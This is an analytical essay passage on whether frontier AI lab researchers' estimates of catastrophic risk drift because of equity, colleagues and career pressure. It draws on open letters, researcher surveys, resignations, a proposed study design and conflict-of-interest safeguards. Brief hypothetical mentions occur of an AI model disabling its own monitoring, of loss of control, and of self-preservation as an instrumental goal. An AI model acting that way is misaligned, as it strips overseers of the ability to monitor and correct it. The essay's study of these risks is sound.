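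A lab employee who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* was asking for a ban on something their employer was trying to build. A small number of staff signatures on such a letter is weak evidence that few staff are worried, since someone could share the fear but disagree about the remedy or, like Carlsmith, hesitate over the wording.

*Pacing the Frontier* was much easier to sign. Financial Express (2026) lists five of Anthropic's founders among its supporters, including chief executive Dario Amodei, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive. The wording was also mild: the signers said that society "may need the option to buy time", which someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

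An invented example shows how much an employer's attitude could affect the number of researchers who sign a letter. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are seriously worried about catastrophe. If managers oppose the letter, perhaps 5% of the worried researchers sign it and nobody else does, for a total of 15. If managers sign it themselves, perhaps 60% of the worried researchers and 30% of the others also sign, for a total of 180 + 210 = 390. The second total is 26 times the first, though no one has changed their mind about the risk, and fewer than half of those 390 are seriously worried.

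The DeepMind researcher who described the interview rules had said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted almost 1,400 signers, but they asked for much less than that, so they haven't proved him wrong.

None of the letters shows whether anyone's beliefs drifted. A signer who now puts the risk at 15% might have put it at 40% or 5% when they joined a lab, and could have signed the same letter in either case. The letters are still evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that labs turn almost everyone into an optimist who sees no need for restraint.

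### Hubinger's public estimate

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with Coxon in September 2026. He wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He also said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

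In a follow-up post that Financial Express reproduces, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Someone who read only the first post might think he considered today's models deadly, or might find him reassuring after reading only the second.

His statement shows that a senior employee can hold and publish a high risk estimate while continuing to work at a frontier lab. It provides little evidence about drift without a comparable estimate from when he joined. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit, and would fit a private estimate of 11% or 60%. He probably risked less by making the statement than someone at a company whose leaders dismissed the danger would have. Three days later, his chief executive published an essay calling for slower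 progress.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon in a personal capacity. He said that concern among employees at AI developers increases with seniority. If that is true, it counts against the idea that long service and large shareholdings make people calm. But senior people also risk less by being open. If junior staff hide their fears to protect their careers, Marks would see a difference between the two groups even if their private estimates of the risk were the same.

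Researchers who are hard to replace also have some power. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that labs respond to internal criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they work for the villains, which would make it harder to hire and retain people. He thought Anthropic had given its employees reason to object by quietly circulating a draft federal law. Under the draft, the government could stop a company from training a model only by winning a case before a single court, and any such order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

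An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* because she wanted society to be able to buy time has an obvious reason to dislike that proposal. If she criticised it under her own name, she would be disagreeing with the company in public, which would be much better evidence of her priorities than a signature alongside Amodei's. If she says nothing, she may support the bill, or she may have decided she could do more by objecting at work.

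## What surveys and departures show about lab staff's beliefs

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% both in industry and in universities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, all of whom had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues.

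If working for a company made people much calmer about AI, we might expect a lower median in industry. The result is therefore some evidence against a large effect of company jobs in general, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier labs.

### Why "industry" is not "frontier lab"

Grace and colleagues compared academia with industry as a whole, which includes people who improve fraud detection at banks or design cameras for car makers as well as researchers at OpenAI. A small group's answers may not change the median. Suppose 400 people from industry answered, 40 of them from frontier labs. If 150 of the other 360 said 1%, 80 said 5% and 130 said 10% or more, the industry median would be 5% even if all 40 lab researchers said 1%.

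The two groups did differ slightly on another question. Respondents imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad", was 5% in both groups. But the median for "extremely good" was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and the median for "on balance good" was 30% in industry and 25% in academia. Working in industry may make people more hopeful about the benefits without making them less afraid of the worst case, or hopeful people may be more likely to choose industry.

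Estimates varied more with how much people had thought about the subject than with where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, and those who had thought about it little gave 5%. The paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. But those figures contradict the medians of 5% that it reports for both groups. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the risk because they are already worried.

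### The wave published in September 2026

Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median estimate had risen from 5% to 10%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Although the median doubled, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents to each version of the question already answered 10% or more. In the new wave, 51% did so across all versions. The median could therefore double with that share rising by no more than about ten percentage points.

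Portfolio gives no separate figures for industry and academia. It says frontier-lab researchers were probably under-represented, because the labs publish less and less at the conferences where the survey drew its sample. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they can't show how anyone reacted to the attack on Hugging Face.

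The rise still matters because belief drift can occur even when a researcher's estimate stays the same. If researchers in general became more worried in 2024 for good reasons, a lab researcher whose estimate stayed at 5% may have discounted evidence that changed her peers' minds.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and separated safety researchers from the rest. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

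| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

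Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less likely to think that misbehaving AIs could simply be turned off or that safety work wastes time. None of these gaps is strong evidence of a real difference, because the groups were small. Industry made up 16% of the sample, and the averages in the table are consistent with groups of exactly 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers. With groups that small, the gap of 0.3 on whether the risks are overstated is less than its standard error of about 0.36.

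The safety researchers stand out much more clearly, but most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents also classified themselves by what they were working on. An alignment researcher at Anthropic could have ticked "AI safety researcher", the most worried group, while a colleague ticked "industry", the least worried. An average for frontier labs therefore can't be calculated from these categories.

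Field also found that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Researchers who took a lab job because they feared catastrophe already knew these arguments. If they later became calm, they would appear in the first row of the table with everyone else there, but unfamiliarity with the arguments would not explain their calm.

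Like surveys of AI researchers, surveys that compare toxicologists by employer can't separate drift from learning and selection. But toxicologists who disagree about a compound can test it on animals and look at records of poisonings. AI researchers have no comparable evidence about extinction, so they have fewer ways to discover that one group has underestimated the risk.

### Lab researchers who have given numbers

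Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

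Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Both remarks are to their credit, but neither shows whether their estimates of the risk have changed.

The interviews don't show what lab staff believe on average either. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Safety teams were over-represented, and Palisade had released only 12 of the 22 recorded interviews. It acknowledges that the sample is not representative, and it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon's warning.

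Nanda, a safety researcher at a frontier lab speaking in a series about the danger, gave a lower limit of 10%, which equals the median among conference authors in the wider survey in December 2024. Nanda may still be more worried than the typical AI researcher, because the 10% referred to extinction alone, whereas the survey also counted permanent and severe disempowerment, and "at least 10%" might mean 40%.

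### Two estimates by the same person

To see drift in one researcher, we would need estimates she made before and after joining a lab, for the same outcome over the same period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public p(doom) figures ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, but the figures don't all describe the same outcome.

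Dario Amodei is on the list at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his wording, "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a disaster from which humanity recovers. If Amodei later gave extinction a 5% chance, a reader comparing that figure with the list would see a steep fall, even though he might not have changed his mind.

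Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is listed at 46%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He sounds more alarmed, and the word "now" suggests that something had changed. But a "meaningful" risk could be 5% or 40%, and he was talking about the very near term, so comparing the two statements doesn't show whether or by how much his estimate changed.

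Evan Hubinger's 2026 estimate of more than 10% within a decade has the advantage of specifying a time period. Nolan compared it with the 2022 wave of Grace's survey, in which the median chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI was 10%. The survey question specified no time period, and Hubinger gave only a lower limit, so the two estimates are not as close as they look. An older estimate by Hubinger would help detect drift only if it also covered the ten years after it was made.

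Joe Carlsmith comes closest to having a usable baseline. He raised his estimate of the risk from 5% to double digits while still outside the labs, then joined Anthropic in November 2025. He may have been responding to evidence, or partly to the influence of people around him who feared AI. If he publishes another estimate after several years at Anthropic, with the same outcome and time frame as his last one before joining, it will be much better evidence of whether his beliefs changed there than most people's recollections are of their own changes. The statements by Amodei, Christiano, Hubinger and Carlsmith described here include no such pair of matching estimates from before and after.

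Small changes in a question's wording can easily shift answers more than the drift a survey is meant to detect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcomes. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. If a lab asked new recruits about loss of control, then asked about AI in general two years later, its median might halve even if no one had become less worried.

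In the same survey, whether the field appears to have become less worried depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the average answer to the direct question about extinction rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates if they had first seen examples of the odds of other rare events.

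Survey results depend on who is asked as well as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard that used an adapted version of Grace's question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it. But the Harvard survey also offered ranges where Grace's had asked for a number, added a word to the question, and took place more than two years later, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from each difference.

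### People outside the labs who grew less worried

Researchers can also become less worried about AI risk without joining a frontier lab. Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, to gather evidence about the technology and its risks. He wrote in 2025 that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more and as events unfolded, and that he had changed his mind often. By then he supported faster development on balance.

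Sevilla's change of mind shows that people's estimates can fall for reasons other than lab equity or lab colleagues. If many well-informed outsiders became calmer at the same time, a fall inside the labs would be weaker evidence of drift. But one person can't establish how common this is, and Sevilla had outside influences too. He worked among sceptics, and people without lab shares can still have personal reasons to be hopeful about AI. He said that he selfishly wanted his family and friends to benefit from it, particularly his older relatives, for whom a ten-year delay could matter a great deal.

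It is also unclear how far his risk estimate fell. Sevilla said he was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but was concerned about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence over their own affairs. If that loss became permanent and severe, it would count as a catastrophe under Grace's question and many definitions of p(doom).

Three of Sevilla's colleagues left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Critics asked whether the founders were doing something they knew was harmful or had talked themselves into thinking it was safe. One participant in the discussion replied that the founders had for some time expressed doubts about the usual arguments for AI risk. If so, their shares in the new company can't have caused those doubts, though they may make the founders slower to reconsider. Another participant thought the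 models released that spring made it less likely that alignment would be easy. People who follow the subject closely evidently drew opposite conclusions from much the same public evidence.

### What leavers say has changed

Researchers who leave a lab in protest usually explain what they think has gone wrong with the company or the race to build AI, but they rarely say what they believed about the risk of extinction when they joined.

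Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Someone whose beliefs had shifted to fit their job would probably stop noticing this gap between what people at the company valued and what they did, so the letter suggests that Sharma's beliefs hadn't shifted in this way, at least not completely.

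Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. These are serious objections, but someone who put the risk of extinction at zero could share them, so her departure is not good evidence of what OpenAI's staff think about extinction.

The departures of 2024 also had more to do with OpenAI than with anyone's p(doom). Miles Brundage unusually gave his own bias as a reason to leave, but he meant bias towards his employer. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reported that Rosie Campbell, another researcher who left that year, said OpenAI had become more closed and the direction of the technology was getting harder to influence. Her account, like Richard Ngo's, is about the value of staying and does not reveal her risk estimate.

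Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, has since said that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. He believes that senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and think the outcome would be worse if they stopped. He has worked at a lab, but he is describing how other people justify their work, and they might describe it differently.

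Bilal Chughtai, who left his safety job at Google DeepMind in September 2026, comes closer to describing a change in his own outlook. The acceleration he had seen since 2022 would be a good reason to raise a risk estimate, but he gave no figure for 2022 or for when he left. According to Asianet Newsable, he still thought companies could coordinate to end what he called a "manic race".

Some departures that autumn had little to do with estimates of extinction risk. Andreas Kirsch left Google DeepMind over military work, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

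### Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best documented, because he discussed his equity. He left Anthropic after four months, and he told Axios that staff had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. If his grant vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have earned him an eighth of it.

Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Giving up the money makes his warning more credible, but researchers who waited for their shares are not necessarily less sincere. Kokotajlo, for example, risked vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

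Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. A scandal confined to Anthropic might have helped OpenAI, its main competitor, but he criticised both companies and called for the industry to slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of his shares, so he was arguing against his financial interest on the main point.

Those years at OpenAI are also more relevant to belief drift than his four months at Anthropic. He did capabilities work there with people who, he said, had often not grasped the danger to civilisation, and he left very worried. If a job like that reliably made people calm, it would probably have calmed him. However, he gave no estimate from before he joined OpenAI, so he may have arrived unworried and become alarmed, or arrived even more worried and calmed down a little.

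He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also claimed that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Revkin, he observed that many colleagues had started calling the path towards self-improving models "crunchtime" or the "endgame".

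If Coxon's account of his colleagues is accurate, fear is common at the labs, and insiders differ mainly over what to do about it. But people who share a fear are more likely to confide in one another, so a researcher with doubts about Anthropic may hear far more such admissions than a cheerful colleague does.

### Why leavers reveal little about those who stay

People who resign in alarm are, almost by definition, people the job did not calm. Two hypothetical labs each hire 1,000 researchers who put the risk at 20%. Over two years, 900 of those at the first lab drift down to 10%, while nobody at the second drifts. If 20 worried people at each lab resign every year and each publish a warning, outsiders can't tell from the warnings that most of the first lab's staff became less worried.

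The number of resignations doesn't show on its own whether staff beliefs have changed. Resignations could rise because more staff had become worried about AI risk, or because the same number were worried but found it easier to leave, for instance because they had recently been able to sell shares. Resignations could fall because of belief drift, but also because of unvested equity, a new policy that reassured people, or a shortage of other good jobs.

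The public also hears about an unrepresentative sample of departures. A researcher who leaves because she is bored, wants to start a company or thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to publish a warning, and journalists have less reason to report her departure. A researcher who stays in her job while her estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 8% does nothing newsworthy. Even a complete list of protest resignations would therefore leave out the people whose beliefs had drifted most.

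People who have left a lab are better sources on conditions there than on what its staff believe on average. They can report what managers rewarded, which questions people avoided and what colleagues said in meetings, and other former staff can confirm or dispute these accounts. Their estimates of AI risk would be more useful if researchers had recorded them earlier.

### A study that could detect drift

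A good study would collect researchers' confidential estimates of AI risk before they join a lab and every year afterwards, and do the same for people who turned down similar offers. Their estimates would show how views changed among comparable researchers who did not join. The table gives an invented result.

| Group | Average estimate before the offer | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
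| Accepted the offer | 20% | 13% | −7 points |
| Declined the offer | 22% | 19% | −3 points |

The fall of three points among those who declined could reflect public evidence that everyone saw. The remaining four points are associated with working at the lab. This comparison assumes that the two groups' estimates would have changed by about the same amount if nobody had taken a job, even if they started at different levels.

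The first questionnaire should reach applicants before their interviews, because a researcher might begin to warm to a company while she is still hoping for an offer. In the experiments with debaters and in Google's prediction market, people's views moved quickly once they had a side or a new neighbour. A study that began on the first day of work could therefore miss much of the change.

Applicants would also need to be sure that their answers couldn't lose them the job. A university or another independent body could hold the data, link each person's yearly answers through a code, and give the labs only averages for large groups. Strict anonymity would be a problem, because nobody could then match a person's answers in 2029 to the ones they gave as an applicant in 2027.

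The question should specify the outcome and the deadline, and it should stay exactly the same each year, including any examples that come before it. With a fixed deadline, a person's estimate can fall as time passes even if nothing has reassured her. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, with the same risk each year, should put the remaining chance at about 16% after five safe years. This would affect people inside and outside the lab alike, so comparing the two groups should largely remove the effect.

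The study would need hundreds of people. Individual answers to Grace's general question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If a person's answers two years apart had a correlation of 0.8, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, the study would need about 210 people in each group, or about 830 for a two-point difference. The large labs hire enough people to fill one group, but finding that many who declined might require several labs to take part for several years.

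Keeping participants in the study would take some effort. When Grace and colleagues tested a $50 reward on a small group, substantially more people responded, so they offered it to everyone. They also kept the invitations vague about the survey's topic to avoid attracting only people with strong views on AI risk. A long-running study could use both methods at the start. It should also keep paying people after they resign, because if worried researchers stopped answering once they left, the lab's average level of concern would appear to fall each year.

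Researchers who decline a lab's offer are an imperfect comparison group. Some will have declined because they were becoming more worried, and their estimates of the risk might have kept rising wherever they worked. Others will join a different frontier lab, and should count as lab staff from then on. Those who go to safety non-profits may face social pressure to be alarmed. If the recruits' estimates stayed at 20% while those of people at the non-profits rose to 25%, the study would find a five-point gap without showing which group had been misled.

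Comparing applicants who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one would help with part of this problem. Which side of the line someone falls on depends partly on luck, such as which interviewer they get, so these two groups should be more alike than people who accept offers and people who refuse them. They wouldn't be identical, especially if interviewers favour candidates who seem optimistic about the company, but their baseline answers would show whether they started with different views.

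A gap between the groups could still come from learning, since lab staff see results that nobody else does. The study could test this once those results are public. Suppose the recruits' risk estimates fell four points more than the others' in the first two years, and the lab then published the safety research its staff had relied on. If that research caused the larger drop, outsiders who read it closely should become less worried too, and much of the gap should close. If they read it and their estimate stayed at 19%, while the lab's staff could point to no other evidence, drift would be the more likely explanation.

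Surveying staff again after they leave the labs would provide another check. If good evidence lowered a researcher's risk estimate from 20% to 13% while she worked at a lab, resigning would give her no reason to raise it again. If former staff's estimates tended to climb back towards their earlier levels within a year of leaving, even in periods without alarming news, their old jobs had probably been holding those estimates down. The study would need to separate people who left because they were worried from those who left for family reasons or a better offer, since worry that caused a resignation might have kept growing anyway.

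## Ways to protect judgement, and whether they work

Pay, colleagues, routine and the wish to justify a job could each bias a lab researcher, and no single safeguard deals with all of them. For example, a researcher paid in cash instead of shares can still be swayed by friends at work, and one who meets with critics may still own shares in the lab.

| Safeguard | What it could reduce | What it leaves in place |
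|---|---|---|
| Cash pay, or selling shares | Hope that the company will grow | Colleagues' influence, status, a good salary |
| Savings that make quitting affordable | Fear of losing the job | Hope for the shares |
| Disclosing shares | Listeners' misplaced trust | The researcher's own bias |
| Publishing views before joining | Changes of mind that nobody notices | The causes of those changes |
| Written conditions for leaving | Excuses for staying | Bias in judging whether events meet the conditions |
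| Contact with critics | Colleagues' influence | Money, and the critics' own biases |
| Outside evaluators | The lab's reliance on people with a stake | The beliefs of its staff |

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Cost is the obvious objection to Scholl's proposal, but it would be small if labs paid only their risk evaluators entirely in cash, since few employees do that work. One participant in the discussion of the proposal estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity with cash would take roughly another $600 million a year for a thousand employees, but only about $30 million for 50 evaluators, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised in its public offering.

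The same participant pointed out that a lab would have to define who its evaluators are and how much weight to give their conclusions relative to everyone else's. Others thought a lab should do that anyway, though it would make it harder for staff to move in and out of the role. Defining the group narrowly keeps the cost down but leaves out the leaders, who own the most shares and decide what to do with the evaluators' reports. Another participant would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold shares, but suspected that this would be too expensive.

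Carlsmith worried that safety jobs would become less attractive if evaluators gave up their shares for nothing. Offering cash of equal value solves this on the day of the offer, but perhaps not for long. Anyone who expected a lab's shares to rise as Anthropic's did before its listing would be reluctant to take cash. Those who did take it would tend to be less optimistic about the company, which may be an advantage in people who check its models.

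Refusing shares can also mean giving less to charity. Two people who cared about AI risk chose differently when they had the chance to invest in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to fund its first round, defended a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thought Anthropic would have raised the money without him, and that his donations would matter most if AI advanced quickly, which is also when his investments would do best. Wei Dai declined, mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, but also to avoid becoming biased towards the company in what he thought and said.

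The choice is less stark for an evaluator, because she can also donate cash. Charities would lose only the company's matching contribution and any growth in the shares. That could be a lot of money, but it has to be weighed against the chance that one biased judgement lets a dangerous model through.

Critics of cash pay had argued that owning shares makes an evaluator's warnings more credible. One participant thought this was true mainly among colleagues. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already believe that labs talk about extinction to advertise their products, so they would find it easier to trust someone with no shares. Jacob Coxon gained credibility by giving up his equity, but an employee can do that only once, and an evaluator has to be credible every time she reports.

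The discussion produced two more inventive schemes. The first would give staff "windfall equity" that paid out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Ordinary shares would also be worthless after extinction, so this would mostly change how staff felt about lesser disasters. Somebody would also have to decide years later whether AI had been safe enough. The second would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them an enormous prize. A sceptic replied that this would exclude anyone without another income, and that others could exploit the evaluators' shortage of money to influence them. A prize for correct warnings would also encourage evaluators to warn too often.

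### Selling shares and being able to quit

An employee who already owns shares can sell them, though not always quickly. Under the limits at Anthropic's listing, a researcher who wanted to sell all her shares would still own at least 55% of them after the first two rounds of selling.

Scholl thought that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but he accepted that these are hard to avoid in a normal portfolio. He was more concerned about the employer's shares, because an evaluator can affect their price much more. An Anthropic employee who held equity had considered committing all of it irrevocably to charity, or finding a way never to take possession of it. The employee didn't expect this to improve their judgement much, but thought it might be useful in a crisis if outsiders could see that someone on the staff was free of this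 bias.

Carlsmith's plan to live in a way that lets him leave comfortably addresses a different problem, which is financial dependence on the job. In an invented example, two researchers each take home $250,000 a year. One spends $100,000 a year, so after two years she has saved $300,000 and could live for three years without a job. The other spends $240,000 a year and has saved only enough for one month, which makes it harder to risk annoying managers.

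### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, because the researcher keeps her shares and only has to report them. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found that virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that people generally discount a biased adviser's advice too little, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed her interest may feel morally free to exaggerate because her client has been warned. She also has a strategic reason to exaggerate, because she expects the client to discount what she says.

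This example, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects can combine. An adviser looks closely at a jar of coins worth $20 and earns more if her client guesses high. If she doesn't disclose this incentive, she tells him it's worth $23 and he believes her, so he is wrong by $3. If she does disclose it, she tells him $28. He takes off $4 to allow for her bias and guesses $24, so he is wrong by $4, which is $1 more than without the disclosure.

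The same three researchers examined both reasons for exaggerating in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment with jars of coins in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other research has found that clients who trust an adviser less after a disclosure often feel more pressure to follow her advice.

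Some experiments have found better results from disclosure, and suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms can prevent the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped to produce the original finding, so he isn't a neutral judge of the evidence against it, but his argument is good and applies to frontier labs. A researcher who has talked herself into optimism isn't lying, and listeners who find her sincere, well informed and honest about her shares may trust her more.

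A disclosure also doesn't tell anyone how large the bias is. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued it. Readers can't tell from this how much to discount the criticism, and would do better to check the article's claims against what OpenAI and its assessors have published. Disclosure is more useful when somebody can act on it. For instance, if an evaluator has to declare her shares to her lab's board, the board can give the decision to someone who has none.

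### Records made before and during the job

Publishing one's views before joining a lab makes later changes visible. Carlsmith said he felt lucky to have set out many of his core views on AI before he worked at one. He also recorded his impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. If his views later move closer to those of his colleagues, readers can ask what caused the change.

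His record is less precise than it looks, though, because a "double-digit" probability of catastrophe would still be accurate if his private estimate fell from 60% to 12%. A public record can also discourage honesty, since a researcher whose estimate falls for good reasons may stick to the old figure to avoid looking bought. Carlsmith refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something that justified doing so. A researcher who wants a private record could leave a dated estimate with a friend.

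Carlsmith also plans to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views. This should make it harder for a researcher to forget the arguments against her lab, but she could meet critics every week and still only practise her replies to them. Writing down the weak points in her own position, as some players did in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment, takes more effort and is more likely to help.

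Another useful record is a log of forecasts. Suppose a researcher writes down 20 alarming events that might happen in the next year, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, and gives each a 10% chance. She should expect about two to happen. If six happen and the events are independent, she has probably been too optimistic, because six or more would happen only about 1% of the time if her forecasts were accurate. If two happen, she has some evidence that her short-term judgement is good, but not that her estimate of extinction risk is.

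### Conditions for leaving

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote down in advance what would make them quit, and has published a sample. They would leave if they came to think Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, or lost trust in its leaders' integrity. They would also leave if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about it. That policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models improve. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason for staying or keeping quiet.

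A list like this is meant to stop its author from making excuses later. The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy soon tested it. A critic argued that most people had understood the earlier policy as a promise not to release dangerous systems, rather than one that lasted only until Anthropic publicly changed its mind. On that reading, Anthropic had either broken its promise or let people misunderstand it, and a condition on the list had been met.

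The employee disagreed, arguing that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. They thought the new version was a better response to how the world had turned out. Their examples of real violations included knowingly misleading content in a risk report, retaliation against someone who reported a breach, and hiding too much from outside reviewers.

The employee may well be right about the new version. But nobody can tell from this exchange whether the written condition protected their judgement, because they used that same judgement to decide what the condition meant. "I will leave if Anthropic is bad for the world" is weaker still, because it depends entirely on the employee's opinion of the company. If the job improves that opinion, the employee is less likely to conclude that the condition has been met, even if it has.

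| Condition | How someone could stay after all | A version that is harder to reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| The company becomes bad for the world | She has come to think better of it | Three named friends outside the industry hear her reasons and all think she should go |
| The company violates its safety policy | It rewrites the policy first | It releases a model that today's version of the policy would forbid |
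| The company abolishes its oversight trust | The trust survives but challenges nothing | By a fixed date, the trust still has no full-time staff of its own |

Participants disagreed about the last row. Another participant thought the Trust had a strong legal right to appoint directors but used little of that power in practice. The employee replied that the Trust receives reports before Anthropic releases a model and is consulted on changes to the scaling policy. If the critic is right, the Trust could fail completely even if nobody abolished it.

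Precise conditions can also fail, because a company can do something terrible that isn't on the list. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was asked at what level of AI capability a company should stop. Speaking only for himself, he said he didn't think he could draw a line in the sand. He would want no part in it if there were clear signs that a very powerful model meant harm. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. This is sensible, but most cases will probably be unclear, and motivated reasoning is easiest in unclear cases. One compromise is to let a precise condition trigger a review with people outside the lab instead of an automatic resignation. The researcher can still use her judgement, but has to defend it to someone who has nothing to gain from her staying.

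### Rules in other professions

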